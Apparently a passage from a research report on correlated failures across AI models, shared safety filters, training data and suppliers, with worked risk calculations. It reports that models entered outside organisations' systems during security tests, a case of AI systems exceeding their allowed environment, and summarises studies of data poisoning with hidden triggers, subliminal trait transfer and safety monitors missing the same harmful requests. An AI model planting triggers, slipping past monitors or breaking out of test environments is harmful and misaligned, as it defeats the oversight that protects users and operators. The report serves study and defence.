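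When two models on HELM were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. The random rate was lower there because most questions had ten options.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how agreement varied with the features of each pair of models. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than two equally accurate models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. A buyer who picks the two most accurate models from different companies may therefore lose more variety by choosing accurate models than it gains by using two suppliers. On Hugging Face, however, sharing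 a developer added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture about 8, more than the roughly 5 points added by high accuracy in both models.

A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Shared errors also distort the grades one model gives another. In a separate test, a judge model graded other models' answers by comparing them with its own. It overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, and it underrated more accurate ones. A hospital that checks its triage model this way would probably underestimate the model's error rate.

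Errors are less correlated between two different models than between two copies of the same model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested four families of small open models on questions with two possible answers. The average error correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. By the formula for the portfolio effect, ten copies of one model at that correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2.

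Begin and colleagues traced much of the overlap between copies to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or other models rate higher. In one family of models, this step alone raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear change in accuracy. But the questions came from a test about common misconceptions, which may have made the models more alike than they would be on ordinary work.

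Errors in a test's answer key can also make good models look alike. Suppose the key to a 1,000-question test has 20 wrong answers. Two models that answer every question correctly will both be marked wrong on those 20, and because they gave the same answers, their measured agreement when both are wrong will be 100%. Two weak models make hundreds of real mistakes, so the 20 faulty questions will hardly affect their measured agreement. Faulty answer keys could account for part of the greater agreement among accurate models.

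### Questions that every model misses

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, and his first release, in June 2026, reported that all of them had missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions. In September an audit traced all 17 to evaluation errors, according to *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), the study's companion web page. Sixteen were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "864 inches²" that no response could match, and one was a truncated answer.

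After correction, there was no mathematics question that every model missed. The same was true of 54 graduate-level science questions, asked with and without answer options. The only question that every model still missed was one of 124 in a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and raters who checked it judged it ambiguous.

A count of zero among 330 questions doesn't prove that shared blind spots never occur. If all the models failed together on 1% of such questions, a sample of 330 would still include none of those questions about 4% of the time. The count also depends on the number of models, and a hospital won't be running 67 of them. If 67 models guessed at random on a question with four options, they would all be wrong only about once in 200 million tries, so a large group can have a tiny co-failure rate even if any two of its members share many mistakes.

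Even when models have a low co-failure rate, users still have to decide which answer to use when the models disagree. The best single model in the audited mathematics test was right on 98.8% of the 330 questions, missing about four. Choosing perfectly among the models' answers would have gained those four. Suppose a hospital adds a second model that misses 16 different questions. The two models then disagree on 20 questions, and the better model is right on 16 of them. Always trusting the better model gains nothing, so the second model improves accuracy only if the hospital picks the right answer in more than 80% of the disagreements.

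The second model is more useful if a doctor can look up or work out the right answer. The doctor would need to examine only the 20 cases where the models disagree, instead of all 330, and would find all four of the better model's mistakes. If the two models shared two of those mistakes, the doctor would find only the other two this way.

### How much agreement to expect

Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement to expect from models with nothing special in common. Suppose half the questions in a test are so easy that no model misses them, and two models each independently miss 40% of the other half. Each is wrong on 20% of the whole test. From those totals alone, an analyst would expect both to be wrong on 4% of questions, but the true figure is 8%. The extra overlap arises entirely because some questions are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately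 written programs.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards using a method from exam design that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They applied it to each answer option separately to also account for unusually tempting wrong answers. Most of the apparent excess agreement on HELM shrank, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

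The method can also hide real similarity between models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors looked almost independent because the method treated any question that all those models missed as hard. When they added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

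Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the HELM models behave independently or are so similar as a group that the method cannot detect it. The Hugging Face models, which came from a wider range of developers, gave better evidence of real similarity because their clusters followed developers and model families more closely than subjects such as mathematics. Jo and colleagues advise analysts to justify their choice of baseline, try several baselines, and investigate when the results differ.

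The choice of baseline doesn't change how many patients two triage models both misjudge. But the reason both models fail affects what a hospital should do next. If the patients are hard for any model to assess, a third model will add little, and a doctor should see them. If the two models share a weakness, replacing one with a model less like the other could help.

### Comparing models by their ordinary writing

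A buyer choosing a second model needs to know which candidate overlaps least with the first. The difficulty of the questions matters less here, because every pair faces the same test. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to rank pairs of models from their ordinary writing, without test questions or access to the models' internals.

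Tieman and Markou gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts, 50 times each, and ran the responses through a compression program, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two texts follow similar patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one. For example, if each text shrinks to 100 bytes and the two together shrink to 160, the distance between them is (160 − 100)/100, or 0.6. They then repeated the calculation with the characters in random order, and used the result to remove the part of the distance that came only from which characters each model used.

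They compared these distances with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the closest pairs and 0.086 among the most distant. Ranking the pairs by a more familiar measure, which compares the meaning of the responses, gave nearly equal averages of 0.141 and 0.139. Two models that seem to express different ideas may therefore still share many failures.

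Distance between models is only weakly related to shared failure. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216, which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. The correlation was negative on all ten tests but clearly different from zero on only four. It also depends on the adjustment for characters, because it was slightly positive when the distance was unadjusted. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models makes a combined system more accurate. A buyer could reasonably use their method to draw up a shortlist, but would still have to compare the models' mistakes on its own cases.

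### When a more accurate shared algorithm lowers the total

When decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their shared mistakes can leave the group worse off, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

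Suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the candidates correctly 70% of the time and otherwise puts the best one last. A shared algorithm makes the same mistake only 11% of the time, but when it does, both firms get the wrong ranking.

The firms hire the two best candidates, worth 15 in total, unless both rankings are wrong. In that case they hire the other two, worth 5. If the firms use separate evaluators, both rankings are wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they share the algorithm, both rankings are wrong whenever it makes a mistake, which happens 11% of the time.

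| Rankings that the firms use | Nobody hires the best candidate | Average value to a firm with its own evaluator | Average value to a firm with the algorithm | Total for both firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate evaluators | 9% | 7.05 | | 14.10 |
| One evaluator and the algorithm | 3.3% | 6.86 | 7.81 | 14.67 |
| The algorithm for both | 11% | | 6.95 | 13.90 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. If the rival uses its own evaluator, the firm gets 7.81 with the algorithm and 7.05 without it. If the rival uses the algorithm, the firm gets 6.95 with it and 6.86 without it. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and get 6.95 each, less than the 7.05 each would get if neither had adopted it.

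Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. They compare the effect to a hiring committee filling two posts. Under the first condition, the committee does better if it ranks the remaining candidates again the next day before filling the second post, because the new ranking can correct a mistake in the old one.

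The theorem proves that such an algorithm exists, not that most algorithms have this effect. In the example, the total falls only if the algorithm's error rate is between 9% and 12.5%, and the loss is small, about 1.4%. Below 9%, both firms do better by sharing the algorithm, while above 12.5%, a firm whose rival uses it would do better with its own evaluator. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

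The argument applies where several decision-makers judge the same people, as when a borrower applies to one bank after another. It mostly does not apply to hospitals that each assess their own patients. However, a transferred patient gets a second assessment, which is less useful if both hospitals use the same model.

### Whether the objections to monoculture succeed

Raghavan later reconsidered the case against monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden, and they concluded that monoculture is less harmful than its critics have supposed (Hedden and Raghavan 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*).

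The most common objection is that a single algorithm could shut the same person out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and every ranking is equally likely. Each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones. Even with a shared ranking, the second firm can hire someone the first rejected, because the first firm's runner-up becomes the second firm's top choice.

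Kim and colleagues tested exclusion with real résumés. They simulated 20 firms with the same job description, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random rankings would have left out about 0.3%. This shows that the models largely agreed about who was unsuitable, but not that they were wrong, since 20 perfect rankings would have been identical and left out 75%. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that passing an algorithm's screening often does little for someone who doesn't get the job, though they accept that an interview gives a candidate some practice.

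Their reply is less convincing for loans. Banks don't have a fixed number of loans to give, so one more bank with a different model can mean one more loan. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) therefore measure an individual's co-failure rate, the chance that every lender's model misjudges that person.

Another objection concerns people's control over their prospects. A single algorithm might leave applicants no way to improve their chances elsewhere, or encourage them to study its weaknesses because there is only one system to beat. Hedden and Raghavan find that these effects can count for or against using a single algorithm. When firms use different algorithms, for example, sending more applications helps, which favours people with the time and money to do so.

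They give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm loses information that several independent ones would have learned. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, with a random error in every estimate of a candidate's quality. The firms either all shared one estimate of each candidate, made their own separate estimates, or shared the average of the separate estimates, which is an ensemble (a single system that combines several). Firms hired the best candidates with the ensemble, slightly worse ones with separate estimates, and the worst with the single shared estimate.

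Firms could therefore share one system and still use everyone's information. But the simulation assumed that the separate estimates had independent errors. Each error had a standard deviation of 0.5, which falls to about 0.16 when ten estimates are averaged. If the errors had a correlation of 0.4, as Begin and colleagues found between the answers of different small models, the standard deviation would fall only to about 0.34. Building an ensemble may also be too expensive, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. If one algorithm relied on a personality test and another on social media, for example, a central supplier would have to collect both for every candidate.

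Averaging doesn't solve a related problem, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the strongest objection. If a hiring platform always shows the candidates with the best record, a good candidate whom the first few recruiters skip may never be shown again, and the mistake may never be corrected. Separate platforms make different early mistakes, so one of them may find the candidate by luck. In a simulation of 1,000 users who each chose the option with the better record so far, the users as a whole identified the better option more often when they were split into several groups that didn't share information. A single platform could deliberately show uncertain candidates, but recruiters want the best candidate now and have little reason to accept a riskier one so that later users can learn from the result.

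## Shared safety filters, gateways and training data

Two services can fail together even if their models rarely make the same mistakes, because a model is only one part of a service. Suppose three hospitals each offer patients a chat assistant built on a different company's model. All three hospitals may screen messages with the same safety filter, and they may reach their models through the same routing software. The three companies may have hired the same contractor to test their models, and they may have trained them partly on the same text.

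| Link in the chain | What it does | Example that rival services share |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies the text from which a model learns | Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages |
| Preference data | Shows a trained model which of two answers people prefer | HH-RLHF, a collection that Anthropic published in 2022 |
| Base model | Gives other developers a model to adapt | Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen |
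| Safety classifier | Screens requests and answers | Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service |
| Gateway software | Passes requests to several model suppliers | LiteLLM, a free program |
| Evaluator | Tests models for dangerous abilities or faults | Irregular, a security-testing company |

### Where the filters come from

A company can send its messages to a commercial moderation service or run a free filter itself. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) covers five commercial services, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Jigsaw, which belongs to Google's parent company. OpenAI also uses its service to filter hate speech in ChatGPT, so a company that combines that service with another supplier's model still shares a filter with ChatGPT.

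Developers of free filters usually take an existing language model and train it further on examples of safe and unsafe text. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the origins of 18 widely used versions.

| Base model | Filters built on it | Versions | Further training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen3Guard, YuFeng-XGuard and Octopus, from Alibaba; PolyGuard, from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2 | 8 | PolyGuardMix for PolyGuard; S-Eval for Octopus; mostly Alibaba's own data for the others |
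| Llama (Meta) | Llama Guard 1 to 4, from Meta; NemotronGuard, from Nvidia | 6 | HH-RLHF and Meta's own data for Llama Guard 1 to 3; Meta's own data for Llama Guard 4; an Nvidia collection for NemotronGuard |
| Gemma (Google) | ShieldGemma, from Google | 2 | HH-RLHF and Google's own data |
| Mistral | WildGuard, from Ai2 | 1 | WildGuardTrain |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI | 1 | OpenAI's own data |

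Fourteen of the 18 versions start from Qwen or Llama, and six, from Meta and Google, were trained partly on HH-RLHF. Other filters combine models and data from several developers. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Aegis-Guard is a version of Llama Guard trained on additional examples from HH-RLHF. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes an Nvidia filter that combines a Google model with reasoning text generated by Alibaba's Qwen.

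Safety filters trained on some of the same data can still behave differently. ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 2 and the larger Llama Guard 3 were all trained partly on HH-RLHF, but in Wu and colleagues' tests, the first two blocked a lot of safe text, while Llama Guard 3 let through a lot of unsafe text.

### How often filters miss the same requests

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven safety monitors on the same 647 harmful requests. Four were text filters (Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard), and three read the internal activity of the model they protected. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary messages, so that none could do well by flagging everything.

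Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent. Some pairs would do so by chance, so the tests of combined monitors are better evidence. The tests used 344 requests that the protected model did not reliably refuse. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them, and Llama Guard 3 missed 321. The best pair missed 108, but it flagged 1.8% of the ordinary messages. When Karne let gpt-oss-safeguard flag 1.8% on its own, it missed 116, only eight more than the pair. With total false alarms held to 1%, all seven monitors together missed 184, more than the best one alone.

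The monitors' misses also overlapped with the model's. Each monitor was 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the model refused as one that it answered. Karne traced this to a sign of harm that the model and the monitors both rely on. A filter therefore helps least with the requests that the model would have answered.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards of different kinds against deliberate attacks, using 100 harmful tasks. With no safeguard in place, two separate runs of the same attack tended to succeed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards differed clearly from this baseline, and the five of 21 pairs with a higher correlation exceeded it by at most 0.026. Among pairs without the guard model (a Llama Guard-style filter), controlling for how easily attacks succeeded on each task against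 the unprotected model removed 71% of the association. Much of the overlap therefore resembles the effect of Eckhardt and Lee's difficult inputs. The main test model dates from 2023 and was weakly defended, so the exact figures may not apply to current products.

Other studies found that filters often disagree. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that four image filters flagged between 1.2% and 12.8% of the same 7.94 million images. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites research in which language models disagreed markedly about the same hate speech. But *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that a Google model and an Alibaba model agreed closely about posts that moderators had acted on, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When models disagreed, people asked to choose the better decision often disagreed too, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from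 unclear rules.

Filters can disagree often and still provide little protection for each other, because some are simply stricter than others. If two filters miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful requests, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that both miss as:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose a strict filter misses 2% of harmful requests and a lenient one misses 10%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 0.2%. With a correlation of 0.3, the pair would miss about 1.5%. At 0.43, it would miss the full 2%, because every harmful request that got past the strict filter would also get past the lenient one. The lenient filter would then add only false alarms, though a buyer who saw a correlation of 0.43 might expect it to catch some of what the strict filter missed.

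### Three models behind one filter or three

Suppose the three hospitals' assistants each receive the same 10,000 harmful requests, and each filter they might use misses 2% of them. The hospitals could share one filter or each use a different one. In the middle row of the table, 30% of each filter's misses are common to all three filters (a beta factor of 30%), and the other misses are independent.

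| Filters | Missed at each hospital | Missed at all three | Missed at one or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter for all three hospitals | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Three filters, with 30% of misses shared | 200 | 60 | 474 |
| Three filters, with independent misses | 200 | 0.08 | 588 |

Using three filters instead of one doesn't reduce the number of misses at any one hospital. It cuts the number of requests that get through at every hospital from 200 to 60, but raises the number that get through at one or more from 200 to 474. The hospitals are safer with one filter than with three equally good ones against someone who needs an answer only once, such as instructions for making a poison, because that person can try all three assistants.

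The hospitals could instead put all three filters in front of every model. Only 60 requests would then get past the filters at any hospital, but if each filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless messages, the three together would stop up to 3%. Karne's results suggest that much of the gain would disappear if the hospitals made the filters less sensitive to keep the combined false alarm rate at 1%.

The models can also refuse requests that the filter misses. If each model refuses 90% of harmful requests and its refusals are unrelated to the filter's misses, it will answer 20 of the 200 that get past a shared filter. If it refuses half of those 200, because it tends to miss the same kinds of requests as the filter, it will answer 100. The three models may refuse different requests, so using different models can still give some protection behind a shared filter.

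### Correcting one filter for everyone

Karne also retrained Qwen3Guard on a wider range of harmful and harmless examples. The filter had caught 24% of the harmful requests that the protected model would answer, and after retraining it caught 89%. It did better on tests from other sources too. If all three hospitals shared that filter through a hosted service, they could get the improvement on the same day.

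Retraining can also make a filter worse. In one of Karne's attempts to reduce false alarms, adding harmless messages that look harmful removed all the improvement on the outside tests. A supplier that checked only for false alarms could have sent that version to every customer. Suppliers therefore need to compare each new version's misses with the old version's.

Users of a shared filter also depend on its supplier to keep it running. Jigsaw is expected to close its moderation service, Perspective, and everyone who relies on it would then have to look for a replacement at about the same time. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) discusses what should replace Perspective. The possible replacements agreed poorly with human judges on one difficult task, deciding when it is acceptable for members of a group to use a slur that targets them.

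### Training data that carries a flaw into many models

If four suppliers train triage models on the same patient records, and those records include too few patients on beta blockers, all four models may misjudge such patients. Cohen and colleagues describe this situation mathematically. When a data sample misrepresents a case, most training runs on it get the case wrong, so retraining on the same data doesn't help much and the supplier needs more data. Adding a second supplier that trains on the same records is much like training the first supplier's model twice.

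Attackers can also deliberately add flaws to public data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents that teach a model a hidden response to a particular trigger. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

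The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, at about 250, whatever the size of the model. If an attacker had needed a fixed percentage, the largest dataset would have required about 43 times as many documents as the smallest. Many developers train on copies of the same web pages, so one set of planted documents could enter several companies' training data, and having a larger dataset would not protect a company. But the researchers put the documents directly into the training data, while an outside attacker would have to get them past the developers' filtering. The largest model tested also had only 13 billion parameters, well below the size of today's leading models.

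Filters trained on the same preference data can have the same weaknesses even if nobody tampers with the data. If HH-RLHF contains no examples of some kind of harmful request, all six filter versions trained on it could be weak at catching that kind, unless Meta's and Google's own data included examples.

Developers also train models on the outputs of other models. According to *ExpGuard*, one filter built on Llama 2 learned from GPT-4's judgements about harmful content. Wherever GPT-4 was wrong, the filter learned the mistake as the correct answer. If a company used this filter with GPT-4, the filter's judgements would depend partly on GPT-4's.

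Generated data can also pass on traits that a person reading it would not notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any list that contained anything else and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Traits generally did not transfer when the two models had different base models. Checking generated data for visible problems may therefore not be enough when several developers adapt the same base model and train on one another's outputs.

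### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM lets a company send requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock and other suppliers through one interface. According to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), LiteLLM had 95 million downloads in the month before attackers compromised it. A company that uses it to avoid depending on one supplier may keep the access keys for all its suppliers in one place.

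Dholakia and Jaff (2026) give LiteLLM's own account of the attack in *Security Townhall Updates*. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, a malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. A second followed soon afterwards. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes, and they were gone by 16:00 UTC. FutureSearch, which first reported the problem to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malicious software stole passwords and access keys.

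The cause was a compromised copy of Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM used to scan its software for security problems. LiteLLM's build system did not require a specific version of Trivy. It also ran every step in one shared environment that held the passwords for publishing new versions. The scanner could therefore read passwords it did not need, and the attackers used them to publish the malicious versions.

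At 95 million downloads a month, LiteLLM is normally downloaded about 88,000 times in 40 minutes. Far fewer companies were probably exposed, because many downloads come from automated systems that repeatedly install the same program, and others request an older version. According to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made package were not affected because it specified exact versions of the software it needed.

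LiteLLM replaced its keys, paused new releases and hired Google's security company Mandiant to investigate. Its staff and an outside firm checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering. The company also began separating testing, security scanning and publishing. On 30 March it released a clean version from the rebuilt system, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). But deleting the bad versions did not protect keys that had already been stolen, so each affected company had to replace its own keys.

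Dholakia and Jaff also plan to wait before adopting new versions of outside tools. Waiting has the same benefit and drawback as staggering updates. A second gateway would protect a hospital against an outage in the first, but if both gateways held keys for every supplier, an attacker could steal all the keys from either one. The hospital could limit the loss by giving each gateway the keys for only some suppliers.

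### One testing contractor for four developers

Between 30 July and 18 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests with Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Meta made its disclosure on 5 August. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

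Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then said all four developers' cases were one issue and that it had told them about it in late July. The four developers had different models but shared a contractor and a fault in its test environment.

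Constantin argues that the incidents are mainly about how companies manage a supplier, and less about four developers separately losing control of their models. That is probably right about the common cause, though the models also had to be capable enough to get into real systems. Supplier management doesn't explain every such incident in 2026. According to Hamit, OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems in a separate evaluation unrelated to Irregular's fault.

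Using one contractor also had an advantage, since Irregular could warn all four developers and had only one environment to fix. But the developers disclosed their cases separately over seven weeks, so the four failures at first looked independent to the public. Incident reports that name the contractor, filter and gateway would help a regulator recognise a common cause sooner.

Developers can create the same problem by using one AI model to both build and evaluate a system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one model writes, defends and tests. If the model can't recognise a type of flaw, it may introduce that flaw while writing the software, overlook it while defending the software and leave it out of the tests. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) recommends adding human reviewers, rule-based checks and AI judges with different training histories.

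## Calculating how many variants are worth having

Every extra model, filter or testing contractor costs money and leaves less testing time for the others, so at some point adding another does more harm than good. A calculation with invented numbers shows where that point is and what changes it.

### One variant or four

Suppose a thousand hospitals all run the same variant of a triage system, and it has a 1% chance each year of failing at all of them. If they instead run four variants, at 250 hospitals each, testers have to divide their time, so assume each variant has a 1.5% chance each year of failing at all its hospitals. This is a small increase, since Bishop and Bloomfield's testing ceiling would allow the chance to quadruple.

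The country can expect 10 hospital failures a year with one variant (1,000 × 1%) and 15 with four (4 × 250 × 1.5%). In return, four variants cut the chance that all thousand hospitals fail in the same year from 1% to about one in 20 million (0.015⁴), if the variants fail independently. With a beta factor of 30%, the chance drops only to 0.45% (30% of 1.5%).

| Arrangement | Expected hospital failures a year | Chance that one cause stops all thousand, or that all four variants fail |
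|---|---|---|
| One variant at 1% | 10 | 1% |
| Four variants at 1.5%, independent | 15 | One in 20 million |
| Four variants at 1.5%, 30% of failures shared | 15 | 0.45% |
| Four variants at 1.5%, two thirds shared | 15 | 1% |
| Four variants at 4%, 30% shared | 40 | 1.2% |

When two thirds of failures are shared, four variants are no better than one in the worst case and worse on average. The table assumes that every shared failure hits all four variants. Some real shared failures would hit only two or three, which would make the worst case rarer.

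### The break-even

Whether five extra failures a year are a fair price for a rarer national failure depends on how much worse it is for hospitals to fail together. Let *k* be the harm from a failure that hits all thousand hospitals, divided by the harm from the same number of failures spread out in time. With one variant, all 10 expected failures are simultaneous, so the expected harm is 10*k*. With four variants and 30% of failures shared, 4.5 of the 15 expected failures are simultaneous and 10.5 are not, so the harm is 4.5*k* + 10.5. The two are equal when:

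10*k* = 4.5*k* + 10.5, so *k* = 10.5/5.5 ≈ 1.9

Variety therefore pays once a simultaneous failure costs about 1.9 times as much as the same failures spread out. More generally, if each of several variants is *w* times as likely to fail as a single one, and *β* is the beta factor, the break-even is:

*k* = (1 − *β*)*w* / (1 − *βw*)

When *βw* reaches 1, the shared failures alone are as frequent as the single variant's failures, and no value of *k* makes variety worthwhile.

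| Share of failures in common | Each variant 1.1 times as likely to fail | 1.5 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.9 | Never |
| 60% | 1.3 | 6 | Never |
| 80% | 1.8 | Never | Never |

If each of the four variants has a 4% chance of failing, they produce four times as many failures as the single variant and also stop the whole country more often (1.2% against 1%), so the single variant is better on both measures. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* describes a similar case, in which each of the varied programs was twice as likely to be vulnerable as the single program, and an attacker with few exploits did 1.5 times as much damage to the varied network as to the uniform one.

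### Losses that grow faster than failures

The expected number of hospital failures is the sum of each hospital's chance of failing, whether or not the failures coincide. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the total depends only on how reliable each variant is, and the most reliable one is the best choice for every hospital. Using different variants at different hospitals lowers the expected loss only if the loss is convex, meaning that it grows faster than in proportion to the number of hospitals that fail together.

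Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals down at once, so that doubling the number quadruples the harm. One variant then gives an expected harm of 1% × 1,000², or 10,000 units a year. Four variants with 30% of failures shared give 0.45% × 1,000² plus 4 × 1.05% × 250², or 7,125 units. The expected harm falls by 29%, even though the expected number of hospital failures rises by half.

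How steeply losses grow depends partly on the institutions around a system. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents acting for shippers strongly agreed on the first day, but how long they kept agreeing depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded, not on the mix of models. A health ministry could similarly reduce *k* by paying for spare beds and keeping paper triage forms, which would weaken the case for a second model.

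The square rule also gives the best number of variants. This example assumes that each additional variant raises every variant's chance of failing by a sixth of a percentage point, from 1% with one variant to 1.5% with four. The table shows expected harm relative to that with one variant, which is set at 100.

| Variants | Chance that each fails | Harm, no failures shared | 30% shared | 60% shared | 80% shared |
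|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.17% | 58 | 76 | 93 | 105 |
| 3 | 1.33% | 44 | 71 | 98 | 116 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 38 | 71 | 105 | 128 |
| 6 | 1.83% | 31 | 76 | 122 | 153 |

With 30% of failures shared, three and four variants perform almost equally well, and two provide most of the gain. With 60% shared, a second variant helps slightly and a third undoes part of that benefit. With 80% shared, one variant is best. The table leaves out the cost of buying, approving and maintaining each variant, so two will often be the practical choice.

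### A small share for the second-best model

The variants do not need equal shares. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) works out the best mix of models for farms that each follow one model's fertilizer advice. Part of a model's error varies from farm to farm and mostly cancels out in the total. The rest is shared by every farm that uses the model, so it adds up. The best mix minimizes the farms' own errors plus a penalty, with weight *λ*, on the square of the total error.

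Moving a few farms from the best model to the second-best costs them some accuracy but reduces the common error. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the two models' average squared errors and *ρ* the share of the error that is common. When there are many farms and the two models' common errors are unrelated, the move pays if:

*λ* > (*e*₂ − *e*₁) / (2*ρe*₁)

If the second model's error is 20% larger and a quarter of the error is common, *λ* has to exceed 0.4. Belgaid applied the formula to five Moroccan cereal systems and limited the average loss of accuracy to 10%. The best mix cut the modelled loss by 11% to 42% and still gave the most accurate model 57% to 92% of the farms. When the models' common errors had a correlation of 0.5, the gain shrank to between 1% and 16%, and at 0.95 it disappeared. The values of *λ* and *ρ* are illustrative, and the benchmark compares models with an existing advice service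 rather than with harvests, so the percentages are a poor guide to Moroccan farming. The pattern of a large share for the best model and a small one for another is still plausible elsewhere.

The same holds for the hospital example. Suppose 900 hospitals keep the variant with a 1% failure rate and 100 use one with a 4% failure rate that also fails in 30% of the cases where the main variant fails. Under the square rule, the expected harm falls from 10,000 to about 9,040 units. If the hospitals instead divided equally among four variants with 4% failure rates, the expected harm would rise to 19,000.

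Variety can also have a best level for reasons unrelated to outages. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports one for slowing knowledge collapse, the loss of less common knowledge when models learn from AI-generated text.

### One small different backup

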